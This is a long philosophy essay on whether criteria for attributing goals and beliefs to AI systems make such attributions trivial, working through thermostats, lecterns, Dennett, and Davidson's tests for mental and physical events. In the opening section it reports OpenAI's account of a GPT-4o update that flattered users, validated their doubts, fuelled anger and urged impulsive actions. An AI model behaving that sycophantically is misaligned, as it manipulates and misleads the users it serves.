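# Whether criteria for attributing goals and mental states to AI systems avoid trivial attribution

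## What makes a criterion for goals or mental states trivial

People describe machines as wanting and believing things. Philosophers, engineers and computer scientists have proposed criteria for when such descriptions are correct, but many of these criteria face the same objection, that anything, even a rock, can meet them if it is described cleverly enough. If the objection is right, we learn nothing about an AI system from being told that it has goals.

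Someone could say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, that a rock wants to stay where it is, or that a language model wants to please the user. The thermostat switches the boiler on when the room cools, and the rock stays where it is. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and usually trained further to give answers that people approve of. OpenAI has itself described a language model in this way. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update "aimed to please the user", by flattery and also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Most readers will take that as a report about GPT-4o and the claim about the rock as a joke. It is surprisingly hard to say what would make the first true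 in a way that the second is not. Fit with behaviour cannot be the whole answer, because the claim about the rock fits everything the rock does.

### Attitudes, goals and criteria

A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, such as believing that it is raining or wanting the door to be shut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. One person may hope for what another fears, so the proposition alone does not identify the state. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the attitude matters a great deal for AI safety. A system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has the war as its goal.

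Philosophers commonly classify attitudes by their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to conform to the world, whereas the world is supposed to conform to a desire (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Propositional Attitudes*). A goal is the condition that a desire-like state is directed at, which the system acts to bring about or maintain. Chalmers observes that attributing goals to a machine is less controversial than attributing desires, because people do not usually think a goal requires a mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *AI Wellbeing* that most theories of belief and desire do not require conscious experience for either.

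A criterion of attribution is a rule for when a system counts as having a goal or a mental state, and sometimes for which one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) gave an early example in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a forerunner of cybernetics. They called active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event.

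Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that "may be interpreted" might look too vague to be useful. The phrase is vague, since a clock's hands come into a definite correlation with the sun every noon and nothing in the wording stops an interpreter from calling that the clock's goal. They nonetheless ruled out the clock because its movement has no specific final condition. They also ruled out the roulette wheel and the gun, but they counted a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as purposeful. Negative feedback, which they went on to add, best separates the torpedo from the clock, because signals from the target correct the torpedo's course according to the remaining error. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, found that the underlying definition of behaviour was also too loose. If behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings,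 then a static object behaves whenever other things move around it. A rock in a stream therefore exhibits behaviour, and only the requirement of an energy source keeps it from being a candidate for purpose.

The phrase "may be interpreted" anticipates interpretationism, a family of views in the philosophy of mind on which having beliefs and desires is being correctly interpretable as having them. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson, who also proposed a test for mental events, and Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. How easily a system qualifies depends largely on what "correctly" requires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is sufficient, and supplemented interpretationism, on which it is sufficient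 only when further background conditions hold. On some pure versions, thermometers might have beliefs and desires, which is a fair reason to require further conditions.

Representationalists hold that a belief is a particular inner representation with the right content and causal powers. Jerry Fodor's version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, requires states that can be evaluated for truth or satisfaction, have causal powers, and largely obey the commonsense generalisations about belief and desire. A representationalist can therefore rule out beliefs in the rock by looking inside it and finding no state that qualifies. An interpretationist cannot, because interpretationist conditions for belief must be ones that an observer could notice without knowing the internal structure. The threat of triviality is therefore most serious for interpretationism, but representationalists also face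 it. They still need a rule for when an inner state has a given content, and under a sufficiently permissive rule, rocks will have representations.

### Three defects

"Anything passes" is a loose complaint, and people who make it have at least three different defects in mind.

A criterion is trivial in scope when everything passes it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) raised this worry about his own definition, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. One could treat the lectern as a fully rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Such an agent would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett granted that if the lectern qualifies, anything does.

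A criterion is trivial in content when it lets an interpreter attribute beliefs and desires with any content to a system. Dennett points out that a thermostat's control mechanism could equally regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if somebody attached it to different inputs and outputs. The mechanism alone therefore gives no more reason to attribute a belief about a cold room than one about a low tank. Connecting the thermostat to a real boiler narrows the options, but an interpreter who may adjust beliefs and desires together could still say that it wants the room cold and believes that boilers cool rooms.

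An attribution can also be trivial because it is redundant, meaning that it adds nothing to a description we already have. Dennett disqualifies the lectern on this ground, since everyone knew beforehand that it would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit. Whether an attribution is redundant depends on what one already knows. A householder may find it useful to think about what the thermostat wants, while an engineer who understands the circuit doesn't need to.

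OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is more interesting because it contains both kinds of description. OpenAI says the model aimed to please, but also explains its behaviour through training. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Saying that the model "aimed to please" might still add something to this explanation. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, with no single chemical explanation that covers just those cases. Attributing a goal to the animal identifies what the cases have in common, which the mechanical explanation leaves out. In an ordinary thermostat, one circuit explains every case, so attributing a goal adds nothing.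 On the surface, GPT-4o is closer to the animal, because flattering users and fuelling their anger look like different behaviours with one aim. If a single internal mechanism produced all of this behaviour, the model would be more like the thermostat.

A criterion can have any one of these defects without the others, as three toy rules show. Under the first rule, a thing wants whatever condition it would be in an hour from now if nobody interfered. Every object passes, so the rule is trivial in scope, but it assigns each object one definite want, which is informative to someone who sees only the object's present state. Under the second rule, only devices with a feedback loop have wants, but an interpreter may ascribe any want to them. This rule is trivial in content, although it excludes rocks and a pass tells an outsider that the device contains a feedback loop. Under the third rule, only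 thermostats have wants, each for the temperature on its dial. The rule excludes most things and assigns definite wants, but someone who has read the dial and knows how thermostats work learns nothing more from being told what the thermostat wants.

### Whether a system has goals, and which

In arguments about AI, people often confuse the question of whether a system has any goals with the question of which goals it has. Someone who sees a stranger hurrying down the street may not know whether she is late for a train or exercising, but has no doubt that she has some goal. By contrast, everyone would agree on what a rock's goal was if it had one, but that agreement is no evidence that it does.

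A proof that many different goals fit a system's behaviour equally well raises doubt about which goal the system has, but it does not show that the system has none. Likewise, finding a neat and natural candidate for the goal does not show that the system has one.

Someone interpreting a language model must supply both beliefs and desires to explain its actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which concerns methods for detecting when AI systems lie, contrasts this with interpreting animals. An observer can usually assume that an animal is driven to feed, flee, fight and mate, and can work out what it probably believes from those drives and its actions. Nobody knows with any confidence what drives a language model has, "if any". In a conversation, even its actions are hard to separate from its talk. The paper adds that many similar attributions may give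 identical predictions in the situations that matter, and that there may be no fact about which one is correct.

### The test cases

Five systems are convenient tests for any proposed criterion. The table lists the verdict that ordinary judgement seems to favour for each system, and a criterion that gives a different verdict needs some explanation.

| System | Does it have a goal? | Which goal? |
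|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | None |
| Lectern | No | None |
| Thermostat | In a thin sense at most | The set temperature |
| Chess program | Yes, at least in a thin sense | Winning the game |
| Language model | Opinion divides | Opinion divides |

The lectern differs from the rock because somebody made it for a purpose. A criterion that counts the maker's purpose as a goal of the object itself will attribute a goal to the lectern but not to the rock. Rosenblueth and colleagues made this distinction when they said that a clock's designers had a purpose but its performance has none.

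Philosophers and AI researchers have disagreed for decades about whether a thermostat has beliefs or goals. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the philosopher John Searle's recollection of asking John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy said that it had three: that it's too hot in here, that it's too cold in here, and that it's just right. Searle called this his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers. Chalmers takes the middle position that a thermostat may lack propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense but plausibly has representations and a goal. Since the case is unsettled, a criterion should probably not be accepted or rejected on how it classifies a thermostat.

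Chess programs were the first case where talk of goals became hard to avoid in practice. By 1971, the best programs were so complex that even their designers could not predict their moves by following the code. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) argued that an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move given the aims of chess, and to expect the program to make it. Dennett called this rationality "pinched and artificial" because the machine was only for playing chess.

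Whether language models have goals or mental states is disputed, so a criterion cannot be checked against an agreed answer. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the models satisfy key conditions from each of several philosophical theories of representation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that the models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intention that literal meaning requires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the view that a language model is something like a photocopier or a printing press, which passes on what people have written and has no attitudes of its own. They defend this view against the objection that models produce new text, but raise a separate difficulty for it, about cases where a model seems to refer to something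 new. A criterion's result for language models therefore does not count for much until the criterion has been shown to give the right results for the rock and the lectern.

### Why "no" has to be a possible answer

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that all machines are purposeful, and cited the roulette wheel, which people build precisely for purposelessness. There is a general reason to want such exclusions, and a little probability theory makes it exact. Let H be the hypothesis that an AI system will keep pressing toward some outcome when its circumstances change, which is much of what a safety engineer wants to know. Let Y be the verdict "this system has a goal". Bayes' rule gives the odds on H after the verdict:

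P(H | Y) / P(not-H | Y) = [P(Y | H) / P(Y | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

Suppose the engineer initially thinks H is 20 per cent likely, or odds of 1 to 4. If the criterion passes 90 per cent of the systems for which H is true and 30 per cent of the rest, the first ratio on the right is 3, and a pass raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. If the criterion passes every system, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the engineer's estimate stays at 20 per cent.

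Even if a rule gives everything some goal, people can still learn something from which goal it gives each thing. The one-hour rule was informative in this way because it described where things end up, but it would have been just as informative without the word "want".

Excluding things is not enough either. A criterion that passed only red objects would exclude most of the world, but the engineer would still be at 20 per cent unless colour were related to persistence.

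## Davidson's test for mental events and the parallel test for physical events

Donald Davidson wanted to prove that mental events are physical events, so he had to say which events are mental and which are physical. His test for the mental counts nearly every event as mental, which he admitted and did not mind. His test for the physical has a similar weakness, but this one damages his argument.

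*Mental Events* (Davidson, 1970) derives a view called anomalous monism from three principles. First, some mental events cause physical events or result from them. Second, whenever one event causes another, a strict law, meaning one without exceptions, covers the pair. Third, there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events. The principles look inconsistent because the first two seem to require strict laws connecting the mental with the physical, and the third denies that there are any. Davidson reconciled them by arguing that a law applies to events only under a description. Suppose a decision causes an arm to move. A strict law must cover the two events, but it cannot describe the first as a decision. The decision must therefore also fit another description, which Davidson took to be physical because only physics promises a closed system of strict laws. He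 concluded that the decision is a physical event. This identity holds between individual, dated events, so it does not follow that all decisions to raise an arm are brain events of one kind.

### From verbs to events

A natural first proposal is that an event is physical if it can be described in purely physical terms, and mental if it can be described in mental terms. Davidson saw a problem if this means only that some physical predicate is true of the event. The predicate "took place at Noosa Heads" (a town in Queensland) seems physical, and if it is, so is "did not take place at Noosa Heads". Every event satisfies one or the other, so every event would count as physical. Excluding predicates that are true of everything as a matter of logic, such as "did or did not take place at Noosa Heads", does not help, because each event still satisfies one of the two simpler ones. The example assumes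 that it makes sense to ask where a mental event took place, but Davidson noted that an identity theory has to assume this anyway. A dualist, who thinks that minds are not physical, could answer "nowhere", but the event would then satisfy "did not take place at Noosa Heads" and still count as physical.

Davidson therefore started from verbs. He called a verb mental if it expresses a propositional attitude, such as "believe", "intend", "notice" or "hope". These verbs take embedded sentences in which the usual rules of substitution seem to fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates this with Superman, whose everyday identity is Clark Kent. If Lois is smaller than Clark Kent, she is smaller than Superman. But she may think that Clark Kent is lovely without thinking the same of Superman. Philosophers call such contexts nonextensional. Davidson conceded that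 his rule for identifying mental verbs was imprecise, since "He knows Paris" has a suitable verb but no embedded sentence. He also said that such verbs sometimes take persons as their subjects. That condition applies to the verb, not to the subject of a particular sentence, so "the thermostat believes that it is cold" contains a mental verb just as "Jones believes that it is cold" does.

The next step goes from verbs to descriptions. A description of the form "the event that is M" is mental if the expression in place of M contains at least one mental verb essentially. "Essentially" keeps out padding. "The explosion that Jones either noticed or did not notice" is logically equivalent to "the explosion", so the verb "noticed" is idle. An event, finally, is mental if and only if it has a mental description. Written out in full, the test is:

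x is a mental event ⟺ there is a description D such that D contains a mental verb essentially, and D is true of x and of nothing else.

Unlike the first proposal, this one requires D to be true of nothing else. "Did not take place at Noosa Heads" is true of countless events, so it singles out none of them. The test identifies mental events by what Franz Brentano called intentionality, roughly the feature of being about something. It does not require them to be private, conscious or immaterial.

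### Two stars and a pencil

Davidson's test counts a collision of two stars in distant space as a mental event. Some purely physical predicate P is true of this collision and of others, but of only this one at the time it happened. In Davidson's example, a man called Jones notices at that same time that a pencil has started to roll across his desk. The collision can therefore be described as the only event that satisfies P and is simultaneous with Jones's noticing. It meets the test because this description contains a mental verb essentially and is true of nothing else.

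Whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the frame of reference, but one can add Jones's frame to the description. Davidson thought the strategy would probably work for every event. One can even describe an eruption that took place before there were any minds as happening a certain number of years before Jones noticed the pencil.

The method also works without mentioning time. Katz (1975), in *Davidson on the Identity Theory*, achieved the same result by conjunction. Suppose a physical predicate P is true of only one event, and S is any true sentence that contains a mental verb, such as "Jones believes that snow is white". Then "Px, and S" is a mental open sentence (a sentence with a variable where a name would go) that is true of that event alone. Katz granted that such descriptions look artificial, but Davidson's definition does not exclude artificial descriptions. Fitz and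 Gumm (2010), in *Anomalous Monism*, suggested a mental version of Noosa Heads, on which every event is either one that Susan believes to have occurred or one that she does not. Neither description satisfies the definition by itself, because each is true of many events, but adding a suitable P to either makes it true of only one.

Davidson conceded that "we have obviously failed to capture the intuitive concept of the mental." He had arrived at the example of the colliding stars while considering the opposite worry, that his test might be too narrow. Reports of pains and after-images seem to contain no embedded sentences, so it was unclear whether feeling a pain would count as a mental event. It does count, but on the same grounds as the collision, which have nothing to do with the fact that pain hurts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* sets pains and tickles aside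 and treats the theory as one about propositional attitudes only, which is closer to Davidson's argument than to the wording of his test.

The test classifies the stars' collision as mental, but it does not give either star a belief or a goal. In Davidson's description, only Jones notices anything. Saying that a star wanted to collide would require making the star the subject of "wanted", which the description does not do. Davidson called the result "Spinozistic extravagance", after the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who held that every physical thing has an idea corresponding to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly finds in Davidson an analogue of panpsychism, the view that everything has a mental side. The analogy is loose, because Spinoza believed that the ideas really existed, whereas Davidson's test only classifies the collision as mental. In the terms used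 for the toy rules, the test is trivial in scope but not in content, because it assigns no content to anything.

The case therefore shows a risk in criteria that require only that some suitable description exist, though it is not yet a case of attributing goals too freely. A language that can relate any event to any other allows a great many descriptions, and such criteria do not limit which ones count. While a language model computes its next word, somebody somewhere is noticing something, so both the computation and the hum of the processor's cooling fan are mental events by Davidson's test. Hilary Putnam's argument that even a rock carries out computations relies on a similar freedom in describing physical states.

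### Why Davidson did not mind

Davidson was trying to show that all mental events are physical, or at least all those that have physical causes or effects. He argued that accidentally counting other events as mental could only strengthen this claim. A proof that covers the larger class also covers the genuine mental events in it, just as a proof that all whales and seals are mammals shows that all whales are mammals. Leaving out genuine mental events would have mattered, but he saw no danger of that.

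The reasoning is sound for claims about all mental events. Davidson's first principle, however, is a claim about some mental events, and such a claim is more easily true when more events count as mental. If stellar collisions are mental, one collision that throws out debris is enough to make the principle true, even if no thought has ever caused a bodily movement. Davidson plainly meant genuine mental events, since his example was the sinking of the battleship Bismarck, in which perceptions, calculations and decisions played a causal part. His argument has to use the principle in that sense, so it cannot rely entirely on the test.

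Davidson's third principle, that no strict law can predict a mental event, concerns events described as mental. On his account, it does not rule out predicting collisions in astronomy, even if collisions count as mental events. A strict law may well cover the collision under its physical description, but no law covers it when it is described as something that happened when Jones noticed his pencil.

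The over-inclusion also creates a minor problem for Davidson's claim that anomalous monism favours the physical only in that it allows for events that are not mental, while insisting that all events are physical. If everything passes the test for the mental, there are no such events. Later expositors tend to ignore this. Yoo's handbook entry *Anomalous Monism* gives hurricanes as an example of events that are physical but not mental, and Hemmo and Shenker's *A Dilemma for Davidson's Anomalous Monism* draws mental events as a part of the physical ones. Both use the ordinary concept of the mental, but Davidson's definition counts a hurricane as mental, just as it does the collision.

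### An immaterial decision in physical words

Davidson defined physical events in a parallel way, as those we can pick out by descriptions containing only physical vocabulary essentially. The word "only" matters because one mental verb is enough to make a description mental, which is why Davidson called the physical vocabulary "recessive". Katz's conjunction therefore does not work in reverse, since adding "and snow is white" to "Jones's noticing the pencil" does not remove the verb "noticing". Davidson did not say precisely which words are physical, and warned that his remarks on the subject fell far short of a criterion.

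However, one can also single out an event by its relations, such as its effects, without saying anything about what the event is like. Philosophers associate the resulting objection with Mark Johnston's essay *Why Having a Mind Matters* (1985). The argument below is a reconstruction and does not use Johnston's own wording.

Suppose that a dualist like Descartes is right, and Jones's decision to raise his arm takes place in an immaterial soul. The decision acts on his brain, and its first physical effect is that a certain neuron fires at a certain moment. Call that firing f, and suppose that the decision alone set it off. We can describe f in terms of cells, places and times, so the description "the immediate cause of f" needs no mental verb. This description picks out only the decision. By Davidson's test, the decision is therefore a physical event, although it takes place in an immaterial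 soul.

Davidson himself called the eruption of Vesuvius the cause of the destruction of Pompeii, and it would be strange if nobody could describe one physical event as the cause of another. Both points count against the objection that "cause" is not a word of physics.

A dualist can therefore agree that mental events are physical, if this is all that being physical means. Fischborn (2024) states the conclusion of Davidson's argument this way: events that have mental descriptions and interact causally with physical events also have physical descriptions. The soul's decision passed the test simply because it had a physical effect, without any appeal to strict laws or to the claim that there are none for the mental. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Related Views* points out, Descartes explicitly accepted that minds and bodies interact, so a conclusion that follows from this premise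 alone cannot contradict his dualism.

Katz had made a closely related point a decade before Johnston, using Davidson's own theory of events. In 1969 Davidson held that events are identical if and only if they share all their causes and effects. If so, every event has a unique position in the network of causes, and describing that position describes the event. Katz saw no reason why one could not describe every mental event solely by its relations to physical events. Davidson later gave up the causal criterion and identified events by the region of space and time they occupy. If the new criterion excludes a decision in an immaterial soul because the decision occupies no region of space, it does so by definition, and no dualist has to accept that definition.

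Davidson's excuse for over-inclusion does not carry over to the physical side. He could safely count seals among the whales, but he could not count fish among the mammals. In symbols, let M be the genuine mental events and M⁺ the events that pass his test for the mental, with P and P⁺ for the physical:

- If M is part of M⁺, and M⁺ is part of P, then M is part of P.
- If P is part of P⁺, and M is part of P⁺, it does not follow that M is part of P.

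If P⁺ contains every event, then M is part of it whatever minds are like. In *Mental and Physical Events*, McGinn makes a similar objection to identity theories that concern only individual events. He compares them to the claim that every mental event occurs some number of miles from the equator, which is no doubt true but not a form of materialism.

### Hybrid events and the Milky Way

According to de Pinedo (2006), Davidson's critics almost unanimously complain that his argument delivers too little monism. *Davidson's Argument for Monism* (Antony, 2003) reaches this complaint through what Antony called hybrid events, which have an ordinary physical event as one part and the thinking of an immaterial mind as another. A hybrid event counts as physical because its physical part gives it a physical description. Antony argued that such events are consistent with everything Davidson assumed,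 yet entail dualism. The soul's decision was an immaterial event described physically through its effect, whereas a hybrid event contains an immaterial part that its physical description omits. Antony also found no obvious role for the third principle in Davidson's argument, which fits the argument about the soul, where monism followed from interaction alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits both Antony and Latham, whose *What is Token-Physicalism?* appeared the same year, with the objection that having a physical description is too weak a condition to count as even a minimal materialism. The encyclopedia then defends Davidson. If every physical event has a physical explanation, as Davidson believed, then the immaterial part of a hybrid has no effects, and nobody could have evidence that it exists. The encyclopedia also gives a reason to doubt that hybrids are genuine events.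 Antony had called them "perfectly unified", unlike an arbitrary pairing of this morning's rain with a distant supernova. The encyclopedia argues that an immaterial thinking has no location, so it is no better connected in space to its physical companion than the rain is to the supernova.

These are good reasons not to believe in hybrids, but Antony's complaint was that Davidson's monism fails to rule them out. The defence works only with the added premise that every physical event has a physical explanation, which Descartes denied because he thought that minds move bodies. The encyclopedia makes the same criticism of an earlier argument for monism by David Lewis, who assumed that physics can explain every physical event that has an explanation. If Davidson may use such a premise, he hardly needs the rest of his argument, because a mental event that causes a movement would have to be physical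 unless the movement has two separate causes. This would follow whether or not there are laws of the mind.

Davidson's later statements weakened the condition further. In 1970 he held that anyone with the right physical concepts could single out each mental event. In replies to critics published in 1999, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he explained that a strict law would concern the distribution of forces and matter across a field of a certain size. Such a field covers far more than an agent or an action, so a description of it does not single out the agent's decision. Davidson then claimed only that "some physical description applies to each mental event". The encyclopedia raises the concern that, on this standard, the thought that 2 + 2 = 4 might count as material because it occurs in the Milky Way.

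This is the Noosa Heads problem again, on a larger scale. Davidson first rejected the idea that an event is physical if some physical predicate is true of it, but his later formula, taken literally, restores that idea. He could reply that he meant only descriptions that figure in strict laws. That makes the claim more substantial, but it also means that an event is physical because of its place in a system of laws rather than because it has a certain description.

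### Restricting the descriptions

One way to repair both tests is to ban relational descriptions, which identify an event through its relations to something else. This removes "simultaneous with Jones's noticing" and "the immediate cause of f", but it also removes far too much else. A date relates an event to a calendar, and a position relates it to other bodies. Without dates and positions, a physical predicate that fits one collision will usually fit others. The ban would also remove mental descriptions such as "Jones's noticing that the pencil has started to roll", which relates the event to the pencil. Davidson made the same point about perception when he argued that if a man perceives that a ship is approaching, an approaching ship must have caused him to believe it.

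A narrower ban is more promising. It would require the mental verb to describe what the event itself is, for instance a noticing, a deciding or a coming to believe. The collision fails because it merely happens at the same time as a noticing. If Jones's noticing is identical with an event in his brain, then that brain event is a noticing and passes, so the ban leaves open whether monism is true. On the physical side, the same rule would require the event to belong to a physical kind, such as a collision or the firing of a neuron, and the decision in the soul belongs to none. But the rule gives us no new information, because to apply it to an event in a brain or a machine, we must first settle the hard question of whether the event is a noticing.

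Davidson hinted at a different restriction when he wrote that physics promises to describe every physical event in "a vocabulary amenable to law". Yoo explains that a strict law, in Davidson's sense, has no exceptions and belongs to a theory that is both closed, meaning that nothing outside its domain causes events inside it, and comprehensive, meaning that its laws govern everything in the domain.

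A vocabulary fit for laws must also let people learn from instances. Davidson illustrated this with Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to green things observed before a certain time t and to blue things not observed before t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. These cases give us reason to expect that emeralds first examined after t will be green, but no reason to expect that they will be grue, since they would then have to be blue. Davidson's diagnosis was that "emerald" and "grue" are not made for each other. One can say the same of "stellar collision" and "simultaneous with Jones's noticing". Even if ten collisions had each happened just as Jones noticed something, nobody should expect the eleventh to do so. "The immediate cause of f" has the same problem. The immediate cause of f does cause f, but we learn nothing from this about what any other event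 will do.

On this reading Davidson's argument does depend on his principle about strict laws, as he intended, but he still has to choose what "physical" means. If a physical description is any description that figures in strict laws, then a soul that obeyed exact laws of its own would be physical, and the dualist could again accept the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition also begs the question of the third principle, because it excludes mental terms from strict laws by definition. If "physical" means something closer to a completed version of present-day physics, the soul is still not physical. But Davidson then has to assume that only such a science contains strict laws, and according to the encyclopedia his work offers no conclusive argument for this. Hemmo and Shenker see a related dilemma in his view that events belong to kinds only under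 descriptions. They argue that one of two ways of working out that view commits him to what they call "token-substance dualism".

The restriction cannot repair the test for the mental if the laws must be strict. By Davidson's own third principle, no mental description figures in a strict law, so no event would be mental. The restriction would have to allow rough generalisations instead. Yoo's examples include the rule that someone who dearly wants something to be true and discovers that it is not will be disappointed. Rules like this have exceptions, but people use them successfully all the time. No such rule covers stars that happen to collide while Jones is looking at his desk.

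One could instead require the description to explain something. The encyclopedia illustrates the distinction behind this idea with a bridge that collapses after a bomb explodes. Suppose the explosion was also the most newsworthy event of the day. Both descriptions pick out the cause of the collapse, but only the one that mentions the bomb makes the collapse intelligible. Davidson's test for the mental requires only that the description pick out the event. If we also required explanation, Jones's noticing would pass easily, because his having noticed the pencil explains why he reaches for it, whereas the collision's coinciding with his noticing explains nothing about the debris.

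We should require the description to explain what the thing that undergoes the event goes on to do. Requiring it to explain just any event would be too weak. Suppose two astronomers bet on whether a stellar collision will coincide with Jones's noticing something. The coincidence then explains why one astronomer pays the other, but it doesn't explain anything the stars do. Jones's noticing meets the stricter requirement because it helps explain why he reaches out.

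An explanatory requirement on the physical side would exclude "the immediate cause of f", which hardly explains f, but it would be very hard to check. Davidson held that physics can explain a particular mental event once we know which physical event it is, but also that we can know there is such a physical event without knowing which one. So his reason for thinking that a suitable description always exists is still the argument from strict laws, with its difficulties.

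On the mental side, the requirement involves more than a single event and a single description. Jones's noticing explains his reaching only if he also wants to keep the pencil off the floor and believes that his hand can stop it. Davidson said in the same paper that nobody can assign beliefs to a person one by one, since each makes sense only in a pattern with others, and that an interpreter has to find the person largely consistent and right. The star does not appear to have such a pattern, but an interpreter who is free to invent its beliefs and desires together might be able to supply one, beginning with a wish to collide.

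## Radical interpretation and the limits of charity

If an interpreter may invent whatever beliefs and desires fit a star's behavior, nothing the star does can count against the attribution. Donald Davidson and David Lewis both tried to set limits on what an interpreter may attribute. They considered the hardest case, in which the interpreter starts with no knowledge of the subject's mind or language, and called the task radical interpretation.

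In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and how he would have behaved in other circumstances. The interpreter has to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Lewis wanted to know how far the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind, and which principles connect the two. He was not proposing a method for field linguists, so it does not matter that nobody could know this much about a person.

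### From behaviour to beliefs

Davidson allowed the interpreter only evidence that someone ignorant of the language could collect. *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (Davidson, 1974) excludes detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together. The main evidence is that a speaker holds certain sentences true in certain circumstances. As Lepore and Ludwig explain in *Davidson*, he assumed that behaviour alone can ultimately reveal this attitude, before anyone knows what the sentences mean.

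Suppose Karl assents to "Es regnet" on wet days and dissents from it on dry ones. His assent depends both on what the sentence means and on what he believes. Perhaps it means that it is raining, and Karl is right about the weather. Perhaps it means that the sun is shining, and Karl is wrong about the weather every day. Both stories explain his assent equally well. The principle of charity tells the interpreter to find Karl largely consistent and largely right, so the interpreter adopts the first story and writes down a provisional result:

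"Es regnet", spoken by Karl at time t, is true if and only if it is raining near Karl at t.

A full theory of Karl's language has to yield a line like this for every sentence he could utter, from a finite stock of words and rules. A reading of "nicht" that works for "Es regnet nicht" must therefore work for thousands of other sentences too. Beliefs constrain one another in a similar way, which is why Davidson denied that anyone can assign them one by one. Philosophers call this view holism. If Karl believes that it is raining, he should also believe that the streets are wet, and if he hates getting wet, he should look for an umbrella. If he goes out without one, the interpreter may have to revise the belief, the desire or the translation. The interpreter therefore assigns meanings, beliefs and desires together, and new behaviour can always require changes to them.

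It is less clear how much agreement charity requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* distinguishes a strong reading, on which the interpreter maximises agreement with the subject, from a weaker one, on which the interpreter only minimises inexplicable errors. Lewis took the more forgiving view. If Karl, the person being interpreted, has had misleading evidence, we should ascribe to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. More exactly, a single method of learning from experience should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. A single set of basic values, combined with our respective beliefs, should also lead to roughly our desires and his. Lewis required only an approximate match because training changes people, for example by teaching them to like raw eel.

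Lewis added a principle of rationalisation, which requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Nothing else Karl could do at the time should have a higher expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable Karl thinks they are. Lewis's other four principles concern language. He preferred to settle Karl's attitudes first, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and then to interpret his language. He thought Davidson's procedure relied too heavily on language and neglected what people's other behaviour shows about their beliefs.

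### Two minds with one umbrella

Rationalisation by itself does little to constrain an interpreter. Suppose Karl always takes his umbrella on a certain kind of morning. An interpreter could rationalise this by treating him as a pessimist who thinks rain is 80 per cent likely or as an optimist who thinks it is 20 per cent likely.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
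| Utility of carrying the umbrella in rain | 5 | 20 |
| Utility of carrying it in dry weather | 5 | 1.25 |
| Utility of leaving it at home in rain | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of leaving it at home in dry weather | 10 | 2.5 |
| Expected utility of carrying it | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 2 | 2 |

The pessimist takes the umbrella because he expects rain. The optimist expects a dry day, but being caught in the rain without an umbrella would be so much worse for him than having one that he takes it anyway. There is a recipe for building the optimist. Let P be the pessimist's probabilities, Q any others that rule out neither kind of weather, and u(a, s) the pessimist's utility for act a in weather s. Multiply each utility by P(s)/Q(s). Each term in the new expected utility is then

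Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × u(a, s) = P(s) × u(a, s),

which is the old term. The recipe works for every choice whose outcome depends on the weather, as long as Karl cannot change the weather.

Offering Karl bets would not show whether he is the pessimist or the optimist. Both would rather have £10 if it rains than £10 if it stays dry, the pessimist because he thinks rain more likely and the optimist because he values £10 sixteen times as much on a wet day. Asking what Karl would do if he learned something new doesn't help either. Suppose he hears a forecast of dry weather, of a kind that comes before 90 per cent of dry days and 10 per cent of wet ones. The pessimist's probability of rain drops to about 0.31, so carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to him and leaving it 6.9. The optimist's drops to about 0.03, and his values are 1.8 and 2.4. Both now leave the umbrella at home. The optimist's values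 are smaller by a constant factor, which makes no difference to any choice. A counterfactual constraint, which requires an attribution to hold for what the system would do in other circumstances, therefore cannot separate the two minds.

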